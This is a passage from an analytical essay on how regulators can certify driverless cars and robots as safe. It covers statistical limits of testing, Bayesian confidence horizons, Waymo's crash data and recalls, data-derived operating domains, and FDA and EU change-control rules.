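The pilot now brings a tenth of the first period's gain but all of its risk, so its value is 0.07 − 1.8 + 0.7 = −1.03. The ban is best, and the pilot is even worse than full release. A pilot also fails if the city can't stop it. If harmful robots spread everywhere in the second period whatever the city decided, the expected loss would grow by 1.8, and the original pilot's value would fall from 0.59 to −1.21.

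Limited release can be worthwhile when harm grows with exposure and someone can stop it in time. Even then, a pilot may not be worth the risk if it is large or provides too little information.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a related conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, society gradually learns whether a new technology is dangerous, but some industries that have adopted it may be unable to stop using it. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster. Private firms adopt too quickly when they don't bear all of the damage.

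Driverless cars and pavement robots usually meet both conditions. A hundred cars will normally kill fewer people than a hundred thousand, and a company can switch off its fleet, although a death is irreversible for the victim. In *Developing Danger*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith applies a similar test to licensing. He argues that the case for licensing is strongest where a failure would endanger people who don't use the product, and where the danger is substantial, irreversible and impossible to make good with money. He would have the developer publish a safety case, answer public comments on it, and sell the product only after an agency had found the safety case reasonable. The safety case could also set out how the developer would respond to what it learned once the product was in use.

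## How much evidence each approach can give

For a city choosing between a ban, a pilot and full release, the pilot is worth running only if it has a fair chance of showing whether the machines are safe. That chance depends on how rare the feared accident is and how far the machines travel. The same two factors determine how much can be learned from fifty trials with a test dummy, a year on a restricted permit, or a fleet already on sale.

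### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a machine has the same small chance p of an accident in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of covering n miles without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. An examiner who sees n clean miles can ask how large p could be before that record became surprising. Statisticians often draw the line at a 5% chance, which gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

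If a machine completes n trials without an accident, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its accident rate per trial, because a machine with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without one. This is known as the rule of three.

The true rate could be far below the bound. The 95% also does not mean that the machine has a 95% chance of being at least that safe. That chance depends partly on how likely the machine was to be safe before testing, which the rule leaves out.

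In the fixed test, a delivery robot had to detect a child-sized dummy in all 50 trials. By the rule of three, a pass gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3/50, or 6%, on the robot's miss rate. A robot that misses one child in 17 would still pass about one time in twenty.

The rule gives an equally weak result for 50,000 miles without an injury crash, a distance that appears in California's rules for driverless-car permits. The bound is 3/50,000, or 60 injury crashes per million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, puts the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million. If each crash injures one person, the clean record therefore rules out only cars more than about 78 times as dangerous as human drivers. A car ten times as dangerous would have about a two-in-three chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without injuring anyone.

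### The miles needed to match human drivers

Kalra and Paddock used the rule in reverse, to work out the required distance from the human death rate. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. Kalra's estimate of 12 years for a hundred test cars comes from this figure. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so comparing those rates takes fewer miles.

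| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, from a record with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A lower rate than human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

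The 275 million miles are a minimum, and most good cars would fail a test that allowed no deaths over that distance. A car 20% safer than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of passing, and even a car five times as safe as human drivers would fail almost half the time. A fairer test has to allow some deaths and count them, which is why the distances in the other two rows are so much longer. Over the 11 billion miles, cars 20% safer than human drivers would be involved in about 99 deaths, compared with 124 for human drivers.

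The human rate is itself uncertain. Kalra and Paddock note that American deaths per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013, and that many injuries and crashes are missing from official records. If a fleet takes ten years to match the rate human drivers had in its first year, human drivers may have improved in the meantime.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, concludes that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving alone, and that other methods may not remove the uncertainty before release either. It recommends pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and rules that change with the results, because regulation in this field "cannot take a one-shot approach". These recommendations are close to dynamic certification and appeared a year before the first article by London and Danks.

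### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

The rule of three is far more discouraging for aviation. The thousand airliners in the earlier example would fly 90 million hours in thirty years. If none of them suffered a given catastrophic failure, the upper bound on its rate would still be one in 30 million hours, about 33 times the permitted one in a billion hours.

Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this problem in a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They began with a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With one copy running, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear, on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure isn't enough to estimate a rate.

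Butler and Finelli then considered whether a team could extrapolate from its progress in removing bugs. In one experiment, the chance that a program would fail on a given input fell from 98% after the first bug was fixed to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug would take longer than the last, and at ten inputs a second the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The extrapolation also assumes that a trend seen over six bugs holds for the next seventeen.

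Redundancy works well for hardware, and a company could apply it to software by having two teams write the same program and comparing the results. Calculating the pair's reliability then depends on the two programs failing independently. Butler and Finelli found no way to justify that assumption, since showing that joint failures were rare enough would again require an impractical amount of testing.

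Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered testing, trends in bug removal, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining this evidence supports stronger claims than any one kind does, but they found that it still falls short of what the most critical systems require.

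*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that Western aviation authorities do not ask for statistical proof about design faults. The British nuclear regulator, by contrast, asks for evidence of good development practice and for independent checks, including statistical tests. It can do so because the software it assesses is usually one of several layers of protection, so no single program has to meet such an extreme target.

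These limits are a serious problem for anyone who wants a fixed test to guarantee extreme safety. They also apply each time a regulator widens a permit under dynamic certification, so they don't by themselves favour that approach. They don't count against a guarantee based on proof, but such a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model it uses.

### Adding confidence in the design

The rule of three assumes no prior knowledge of the machine. In practice, a company has designed, analysed and tested its robot before first driving it in public, so it should have some reason to think the robot is safe. Bishop and colleagues combine that earlier confidence with the record of safe operation.

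Suppose the earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that a machine has no dangerous fault. If it has none, its design will never cause an accident. There is a 10% chance that it has a fault, and nobody knows how often the fault would cause accidents. So even before the machine has travelled, its chance of an accident-free future is at least 90%.

The machine then completes n miles without an accident. Let s be the chance that a faulty machine would have managed this. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the next n miles will also be safe is

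(0.9 + 0.1 × s²) / (0.9 + 0.1 × s).

The denominator is the chance of one safe run of n miles, and the numerator is the chance of two in a row.

The assessor does not know s, so she uses the value that gives the worst result. If s is close to 0, the fault is so severe that it would almost certainly have caused an accident already, so a machine that has had none is probably sound. If s is close to 1, the fault is so mild that it probably won't cause an accident in the next n miles either. The worst case is in between, at about s = 0.49, where the result is 97.4%. For the next 10n miles, s¹¹ replaces s² in the formula. The worst value of s is then about 0.78, and the result is 92.7%.

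Bishop and colleagues call this conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor has to defend only the initial 90% and doesn't have to guess how bad the fault might be. The 94% in the table below comes from the paper, and the other results follow from its formula.

| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Chance that the next n miles are safe, after n safe miles | Next 5n miles | Next 10n miles |
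|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | at least 82.8% | 65.2% | 59.6% |
| 90% | at least 97.4% | 94.0% | 92.7% |
| 99% | at least 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

Experience helps most with the near future. The guaranteed chance of safe driving falls back towards the initial confidence over distances much longer than the distance already travelled. An assessor with no view about the design gets a much weaker result. If she starts by treating every accident rate as equally plausible, n safe miles give her about a 50% chance that the next n will be safe, and only about a 9% chance for the next 10n. Most of the 92.7% therefore comes from confidence in the design, with very little from the miles driven.

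Strong prior confidence also reduces the distance a car must drive for a comparison with human drivers, but not by enough. Bishop and colleagues cite an analysis that starts with 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than the target of one death per 100 million miles. The car would still need to drive 69 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that it met the target. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem writes that strong claims remain hard to prove even with such prior confidence taken into account.

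### From confidence to the size of a fleet

Bakirtzis and colleagues call for clear thresholds for widening a permit but do not set any. Bishop and colleagues' method could provide one. An official chooses an acceptable risk, such as a 5% chance of any accident before the next review. If the initial confidence is 92%, the machines may travel about five times as far as they have already travelled safely. Each safe mile adds about five miles to this distance, which Bishop and colleagues call the confidence horizon.

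A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. One safe year supports the next five if the number of vehicles stays the same, but only about the next year and a half if a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate from the start. By the same reasoning, if a fleet doubles every year, its safe record supports about the next 2.6 years however long it has run, because its future driving grows in proportion to the driving it has already done.

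Bishop and colleagues give the example of a company that runs five industrial vehicles for two years without an accident. That record would support another ten years of operation with the same five vehicles. If the company instead starts adding ten vehicles a month, this horizon drops to about ten months before it begins to recover. If it adds only three a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. A permit that set the slower schedule would give officials more time to react to what they learned from the first vehicles.

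A company could have a perfect year with ten robots and then ask to run a thousand. In their first month, the thousand robots would cover more than eight times the distance that the ten covered all year, so the perfect year is little evidence of how that month would go. An official who checked only that last year had gone well would miss this.

The method also gives a crude rule for withdrawing permission. The 90% was confidence that the machine had no dangerous fault, so one accident caused by its design refutes the claim and the horizon falls to zero. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, because a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car meant to go 100 million without one. The rule is too harsh for a large fleet, which will eventually have serious accidents even if every car is as safe as required. The method does not yet cover the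 period after the first accident but before there are enough accidents for ordinary statistics, which Bishop and colleagues leave to later research. A regulator would most often have to decide during this period.

### What the starting confidence must rest on

The initial 90% has to come from the design, the development process and tests before deployment, because basing it on the safe miles would count the same evidence twice. Bishop and colleagues think a high figure is plausible for a vehicle that does a simple task in a closed place such as a mine. Such a vehicle can carry a separate safety monitor that does little more than detect an obstacle and brake, which is simple enough for engineers to check very thoroughly.

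They give two examples of how badly such confidence can fail. The early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first Ariane 5 rocket had a control system that was certain to destroy it. Experienced teams had built and checked both. They treat how much confidence good development practice should produce as a separate problem, but say the result mostly depends on it. An official could count how many machines approved on similar evidence later turned out to have a dangerous fault, but for a new kind of machine there may be almost no earlier approvals to examine.

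Driverless cars are harder, because nobody can credibly claim that one has no dangerous faults. A company might instead claim 80% confidence that its cars cause at most one fatal accident per 100 million kilometres, which is close to the human average. Over a short trial, that rate is practically zero, so the formula still works. In an example by Bishop and colleagues, each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month and the decision-maker wants a 90% chance of no accident. One safe month with one car supports running three cars the next month and, if that month is also safe, nine the month after.

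There is no earlier record to draw on for the first of those months, so the only guarantee is the initial 80%, below the 90% the decision-maker asked for. The company may have good reason to think the real risk is much smaller, and a trained driver in the car would reduce it further. But people near the first car are relying entirely on the company's confidence in its design, however cautious the later steps are.

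Over longer periods, starting from the claim that the accident rate is low also works less well than starting from the claim that it is zero. If the assessor only ever assumed that a machine fails at most once in a thousand trips, the formula would still predict failures at that rate after a billion safe trips. Bishop and colleagues say a company would need to keep adding evidence from simulation and formal checks as its fleet grew. Supporters of guarantees before deployment want the same kind of work, so their methods and gradual release depend on each other more than the debate suggests.

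The formula also assumes that the chance of an accident on each trip stays the same from past miles to future ones. If the company changes the software or sends the machine to steeper streets, the earlier record may no longer apply. The past trips must also be a fair sample of the future ones, and one test vehicle can't visit every district where a fleet will later work. This is a statistical reason to approve use-context pairs, because a permit that keeps the machine, the task and the surroundings the same also keeps the calculation valid. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises later work that extends the method to changed vehicles when there is reason to believe the change was an improvement.

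### What driverless fleets have shown

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock could cite only 1.3 million miles and 11 crashes by Google's test cars, the predecessors of Waymo's. That was too little data to compare the cars with human drivers on injuries or deaths. By October 2023, Waymo had driven 7.14 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers, though the Waymo rate corresponds to only three crashes.

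A later peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It divides crashes into eleven types and takes the human rates from police reports and state mileage records. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than human drivers.

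CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo's June 2026 update covered more than 220 million miles to the end of March. EVwire gives both the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, such as a 94% reduction and 45 crashes avoided for those causing serious injury or death. Together, these figures imply the number of crashes Waymo had and the number human drivers would have had.

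| Crashes over 220 million miles | Human drivers, expected | Waymo, actual | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for uncertainty in the human rates, so they are somewhat too narrow. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain differences this large.

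Bias is a more serious worry than chance, since these are Waymo's own figures. IIHS, the insurance industry's institute, independently studied an earlier period but also had to use Waymo's mileage. It found a 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes, based on 64 driverless crashes, and the same kind of calculation gives an interval of about 59% to 75%. It also found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

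The institute's researchers had to decide which crashes to count, because companies report even trivial bumps involving automated cars, while human drivers often don't report theirs. The researchers judged only 22% of the 736 reports from all companies comparable with police records. The difference for Waymo would disappear only if they had wrongly left out 136 driverless crashes. That seems unlikely, but smaller errors could easily move the 68% by several points.

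The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the benchmark. The average includes drunk drivers, and Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal American crashes. A car could therefore beat the average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. On the other hand, Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hit its car, and this works against it.

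The largest gap in these results is that they cover only Waymo. They are good evidence about that company but very little evidence about driverless cars in general. The institute also identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but it could not calculate crash rates because it had no mileage for either company.

Deaths remain the hardest outcome to assess. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. At about four million miles a week, it would have passed that distance in early July. But their test requires a record with no deaths. A single death over 271.3 million miles would raise the upper bound on the death rate from 1.1 to about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. The human rate they used also covers all kinds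 of American roads, whereas Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same areas.

The cars also ran different software versions over those miles. They drove roughly 25 million miles in about twelve weeks on the release with the school-bus fault. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper bound on that release's death rate would have been about 12 per 100 million miles, eleven times the human rate. A tighter bound would require assuming that the record of earlier versions still applies.

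All of this evidence exists only because Waymo put its cars on public roads. A hundred test cars driving day and night at the 25 miles an hour that Kalra and Paddock assumed would cover about 22 million miles a year. Waymo's fleet now drives that far in less than six weeks. Even 7 million miles in three metropolitan areas were enough to show a large difference in injuries.

Waymo's total mileage is less useful to a regulator who approves one place at a time. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have a crash causing serious injury or death about once every 4.6 million miles in the areas it serves. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would have to drive nearly 14 million miles in a city without such a crash to show, from that city's data alone, that they did better than human drivers there. They had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by the end of June. A regulator deciding about Atlanta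 would therefore have to rely partly on the record from Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, which supplied almost two-thirds of Waymo's miles.

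## Whether evidence carries over to a new context or a new version

Widening a permit always requires an inference from existing evidence, like the one from Phoenix to Atlanta, because the new use-context pair has little or no record of its own. The inference can fail if the new place differs from the old one in a way that matters, or if the machine has changed since the company collected its evidence. Waymo's recalls include examples of both.

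### What a mileage total leaves out

London and Danks give mileage some weight, since a car with two million accident-free miles has probably driven in several kinds of context. But if nobody chose those contexts, most of the miles may have been on easy roads. They want developers to plan trips that put the vehicle in the situations a regulator needs to know about.

A gap in the conditions that evidence covers can last for years. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a flood-related recall of driving systems produced since March 2022. Its chronology begins with an event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. By then the fleet had driven more than 220 million miles. Presumably few of those miles were on flooded fast roads, so they provided almost no evidence about how the cars would behave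 there.

Conditions can also change suddenly in a familiar place. During a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic because the traffic lights were out, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). The company had years of experience in the city, but nearly all of it was with working traffic lights.

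In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik try to list what a complete description of a driving domain would have to include. Besides weather, road type and time of day, their list covers the slope and friction of the road, glare, icing, local driving customs, the age of the map, and rare features such as toll booths. They also list the objects and events a car must respond to, the manoeuvres it must perform, and faults in its own equipment. They offer all this as a starting point and doubt that any such list could be complete.

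Even an incomplete list of conditions produces far too many combinations to test. Twenty conditions with three settings each, such as no rain, light rain and heavy rain, give 3²⁰ or about 3.5 billion combinations. At one minute per test, testing them all would take more than 6,600 years. A few dozen well-chosen tests can instead include every pair of settings at least once, but they would miss many faults that appear only when three or more conditions coincide.

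London and Danks also suggest measuring how often a vehicle meets situations that its developers' models did not predict. They expect such surprises to correlate with failures. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate, which he credited to Alan Turing, that can turn a log of situations into a forecast. Suppose the delivery robot's operator sorts 10,000 encounters into types and finds six types that occurred exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is then about 6 in 10,000. A regulator could wait for this figure to fall before reducing supervision. However, the estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same streets and seasons as past ones, so it is least reliable when the company asks to move to a new city.

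### Drawing the boundary from data

There is no agreed measure of how close two contexts are, but engineers can calculate how close a new condition is to those they have already recorded. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to derive an operational design domain from recorded data. Engineers normally write the domain at the start, from expert knowledge.

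Each recorded condition becomes a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as the slope, rainfall and light level on one stretch of pavement. The engineer centres a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, on each point. The kernel equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away. A new condition x then gets a score from all N kernels:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

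If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the condition lies inside the boundary.

Suppose the delivery robot has worked only on slopes of 2° and 4°, and each kernel has a width of 1°. On a 3° slope, each of the two kernels gives 0.61, so the score is 1 − 0.39² = 0.85. The score is 0.61 on a 5° slope and 0.01 on a 7° slope. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot may use the 3° slope but not the 5° one, although neither has been tested. The method therefore allows the robot to operate in small gaps between tested conditions, but only slightly outside their range.

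The program gives wider kernels to points with close neighbours and narrower ones to isolated points, so a single odd trip extends the boundary very little. To set the threshold, the engineer holds back some of the recorded conditions and uses them to choose a value that would wrongly exclude at most a given share, such as 10%, of similar conditions. If some conditions are known to lie outside the domain, the program shrinks the nearby kernels until every such condition scores below a set limit.

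Christensen and colleagues tried the method on data for two parts of a planned aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. They knew the true domain, so they could check a million test conditions against it.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test conditions that were truly inside the domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
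| Accepted conditions that were truly inside | over 99% | over 99% |
| Conditions inside the domain that the method accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The boundary almost never included a condition from outside the domain, but it excluded roughly half of the conditions it should have accepted. The recorded flights had not covered large parts of the domain, and the 10% limit on wrong exclusions applies only to conditions like those recorded. For a first permit, it is better to exclude too much than too little, because a robot missing some deliveries on a safe street is less serious than it risking injury to someone on a dangerous one.

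A simpler method draws the tightest shape without dents around all the recorded points, but that shape can enclose dangerous regions. In another test, Christensen and colleagues marked part of the vertical domain as forbidden. The simple shape wrongly accepted 54.7% of test conditions there. The kernel method wrongly accepted 4.2%, and only 0.55% once it had examples of forbidden conditions.

The same score can serve as a monitor while the robot is working. It falls smoothly as conditions move away from the record, so the robot could slow down at 0.9 and call an attendant at 0.85, before it reached the boundary at 0.8. Testers could also use the score to choose what to test next, sending the robot under supervision into conditions just outside the boundary.

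The most important limit is that the boundary marks where a machine has been, whether or not it was safe there. Christensen and colleagues say that unsafe conditions stay inside the boundary if they are in the recorded data. If the delivery company ran its robots in heavy rain for a month, the boundary would grow to include heavy rain even if several robots slid off kerbs, unless someone labelled those trips as failures. The calculation also can't use anything the engineer left out of the coordinates. A quiet street and the same street on market day would get the same score if nobody measured crowds.

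The method becomes less reliable as the number of measurements grows. In a test with five measurements and sparse data, the region it found at one fixed threshold overlapped the true region by less than 3% with the standard width setting, but by up to 59% with another. Koopman and Fratrik list far more than five conditions. Christensen and colleagues did not test whether the boundary remains accurate when operating conditions drift from those in the development data. They present the boundary as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case.

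The paper's definition of similar domains would be less useful to a regulator. Two domains count as similar if they lead to the same set of outputs, however often each output occurs. By that standard, a street where the robot makes an emergency stop once a year could be similar to one where it makes one every hour. The paper leaves a definition that accounts for frequency or danger to later work.

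### From city streets to freeways

In January 2024, Waymo began carrying employees on Phoenix freeways with nobody behind the wheel. It opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. This resembles the staged approach that London and Danks recommend, although Waymo planned the stages itself.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix five months later, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. A company safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 8 June, Waymo decided to issue a recall.

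The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. A later summary of the same recall, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), dates the start of the software update to 16 June. As with the flooded roads, Waymo narrowed the permitted conditions on its own initiative.

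London and Danks emphasise contexts that nobody can list in advance, but any tester would list roadworks, and the Phoenix freeway closures were planned. Cars also meet roadworks on city streets, so their record there may have looked relevant. Freeway speeds are higher and the closures look different, so a tester who ticked off "construction" after city trials would have treated two different contexts as one.

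The seven events in May raise the question of whether bad results in one city should count in another. They should, because a company uses good results in one city to support expansion to another. After 19 April there was evidence of a fault in how the cars handled freeway closures, and any car with the same software might have had it, in Phoenix or elsewhere. A cautious regulator might have suspended freeway driving everywhere until the company understood the cause. That would have been costly and might have proved unnecessary, because NHTSA describes two causes. Some cars may have failed to recognise a zone, while others gave too much priority to avoiding different hazards. But suspending an untested permission for a few weeks usually does less harm than letting cars with a known fault keep driving.

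### A feature that was safe until another one changed

Waymo attributes the school-bus failures to its August 2025 software release, not to a new city. It told NHTSA that its cars already had a feature that stops them from blocking buses, and that this caused no such failures until the release changed the predictions the feature acts on. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025) describes a possible example of this. A car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off.

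The explanation may be incomplete. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025. That count begins three months before the release, so it could include incidents with another cause.

Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October and, after tests that the company considered successful, released a correction ahead of the normal schedule. On 12 January 2026, a car in Austin with the correction installed was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

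The November correction had changed how the software weighed blocking a bus against staying still, but it could not protect against a wrong answer from a person. This case suggests that London and Danks's ensemble should also include the people who advise the vehicle. Tests of the software alone would not be evidence of how the software and those people perform together.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how much the correction helped. By January, Austin had recorded at least two dozen violations, at least four of them since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Those figures would suggest a clear improvement, but most of the incidents in NHTSA's own count came after the correction, according to a Reuters report of November 2026 in Claims Journal. The total remains undisclosed, according to Bot Mutiny's blog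 post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Without that total and the number of bus encounters, outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March is also weak evidence. Some incidents never lead to a citation, including the first one in the company's chronology, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that its cars are better around school buses than human drivers, who commit more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That could well be true, but comparing the two totals can't show it because the city has far more human drivers than Waymo cars.

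Waymo presents its recalls as signs of a working safety process, according to *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026), which also lists earlier recalls over gates and chains, telephone poles and vehicles under tow. Critics say the company learns about its blind spots only after incidents. The events fit both descriptions, but it matters more to a regulator whether each discovery leads to tests that would catch the next fault of the same kind. The incidents after November are a reason to doubt that it does.

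### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same difficulty with medical software. A program that looks for tumours in scans may improve if its maker retrains it on more scans, but a full application for every version would delay the improvement. In 2022 Congress allowed the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In December 2024 the FDA issued guidance on what such a plan should contain for AI, which it reissued in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

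1. The maker describes each change it expects to make, such as retraining the program to read images from a second brand of scanner. It says whether the change will reach every device or differ between hospitals, and whether it will happen automatically.
2. The maker writes a protocol for carrying out the changes. The protocol covers how it will collect data and keep training data apart from test data, how it will retrain the program, which results will count as a pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
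3. The maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another and what they might do together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device. If it authorises the device, it authorises the plan too.
5. When the maker later makes a planned change and the new version passes, it can release that version without another application. If the version fails, the maker must not release it under the plan. Any change outside the plan falls back under the ordinary rules, which require a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

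In February 2020, before Congress acted, the agency authorised Caption Guidance, a program that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan for future changes to it.

The device has to keep its intended use, but a change control plan can include a limited expansion, for example to patients for whom the maker had too little data at first. In the terms of dynamic certification, the FDA can approve a new context before the evidence for it exists, on condition that the evidence later meets a standard set in advance. The maker then judges whether it does. The plan is therefore a fixed test for future versions. Making one decision instead of many saves the regulator time but also gives it less opportunity to learn between versions.

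If Waymo had worked under such a plan, and the plan had allowed it to improve how its cars predict other road users, the August 2025 release would have been a planned change. The plan would have stopped the release only if the protocol had included a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. The third step is relevant here, since the fault came from a new predictor acting through an old feature, but somebody would still have had to think of that interaction. The reviewers of the 737 MAX found a similar weakness when they examined the combined effect of separate changes.

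The EU's AI Act uses the same idea to decide when a high-risk AI system needs a new assessment. The system needs one after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in its technical documentation are not substantial modifications. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

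These rules have little practical history yet. After a postponement in 2026, the duties for high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own approval laws, so its rules are only an example that driverless-car regulation could copy.

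The European version depends more on the provider's honesty than the American version does. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it also decides which future changes to describe as planned. It could describe them broadly enough to cover almost anything. In the US, an FDA reviewer can reject a vague plan before the device goes on sale.

### Keeping a safety case current

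A change control plan covers changes the company makes on purpose. The machine's surroundings can also change, even if the machine hasn't, and a safety case written before release may then rest on assumptions that no longer hold. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company could keep a safety case's argument up to date for as long as its vehicles are on the road.

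They attach a measurement, called a safety performance indicator, to individual claims in the safety case. Their example is a driverless truck that travels between depots on motorways and is not designed for heavy snow. One claim is that the truck recognises heavy snow, and the indicator is how often it fails to do so. Another is that the truck stops safely when it leaves its permitted conditions, and the indicator is the share of attempted stops that succeed.

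If an indicator crosses its threshold, engineers look for the cause. They may find that the original assumption or threshold was unrealistic and recalibrate it. If they find instead that the truck is less safe than claimed in the safety argument, they may change its sensors or keep it off more roads in winter, then revise the argument to match. A deeper flaw may require changing the template the company uses for all its safety cases. New laws, new standards and incidents on the road can also trigger a review.

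The truck example contains a flaw of this deeper kind. The template includes claims that the truck monitors its conditions correctly and notices when it has left its permitted domain, but no claim that the truck then stops. Loba and colleagues add the missing claim and say that the template needs correcting too. Waymo's January incident shows why such gaps matter. The car noticed the bus and stopped, but the remote assistant then gave it a wrong answer. A safety case that included a claim about those answers and an indicator of how often they were wrong might have revealed the problem sooner.

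Recalibration is the part most open to abuse. A company whose trucks fail to detect heavy snow too often could raise the acceptable failure rate and keep driving. Loba and colleagues say that a company must never operate with an invalid safety argument, but they write for manufacturers and don't require an outside authority to approve a new threshold. For these indicators to support dynamic certification, the regulator has to see every time a threshold is crossed and agree to every recalibration. Crossing some thresholds should also automatically narrow the permit until the engineers have found the cause. The paper demonstrates its method on a small worked example, not on a fleet.

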